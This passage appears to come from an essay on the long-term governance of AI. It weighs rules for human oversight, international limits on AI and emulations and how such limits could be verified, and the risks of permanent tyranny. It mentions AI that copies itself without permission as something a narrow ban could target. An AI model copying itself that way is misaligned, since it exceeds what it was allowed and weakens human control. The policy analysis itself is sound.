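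People also have to understand what they are voting on. *The Division of Understanding* (2026) models how the organization of work affects voters' ability to hold politicians to account. Specialists know one narrow task, while coordinators learn how the parts fit together, which also helps them judge policies. In the model, AI's effect depends on which of these jobs it replaces. If AI replaced coordinators, fewer people would gain knowledge at work that helps them judge policies.

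### Whether countries could agree on limits

Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of important decisions, limiting what AI can own and taxing what it earns. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more wealth a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. If only some countries adopted the rules, the countries with the strongest economies could be those where people had the least power.

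Governments have occasionally solved problems like this. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, helped by the fact that scientists could measure the damage, few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were affordable. Limits on AI or emulations would be harder to agree on, because a country that cheated could gain a great deal. They would also be harder to check, because inspectors would have to find the computer running a program and also understand what the program was doing.

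Shulman thinks emulations could help with the checking. Two rival countries could form joint teams from copies that each side trusted. The teams could inspect secret weapons programs, send out only short public messages, and then return to an earlier saved state so they remembered nothing of what they saw. But a government could use billions of identical, loyal copies as soldiers and police, and a dictatorship with such a force might never fall.

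Bostrom accepts that a singleton could become a permanent, worldwide tyranny, and treats what to do now as a separate question. Sotala expects every attempt to control evolution to fail. At the speeds in the examples above, selection would usually take decades or longer to do serious harm, while a bad world government could do it at once. This difference favors starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, and waiting for evidence that harmful selection has begun before making broader ones.
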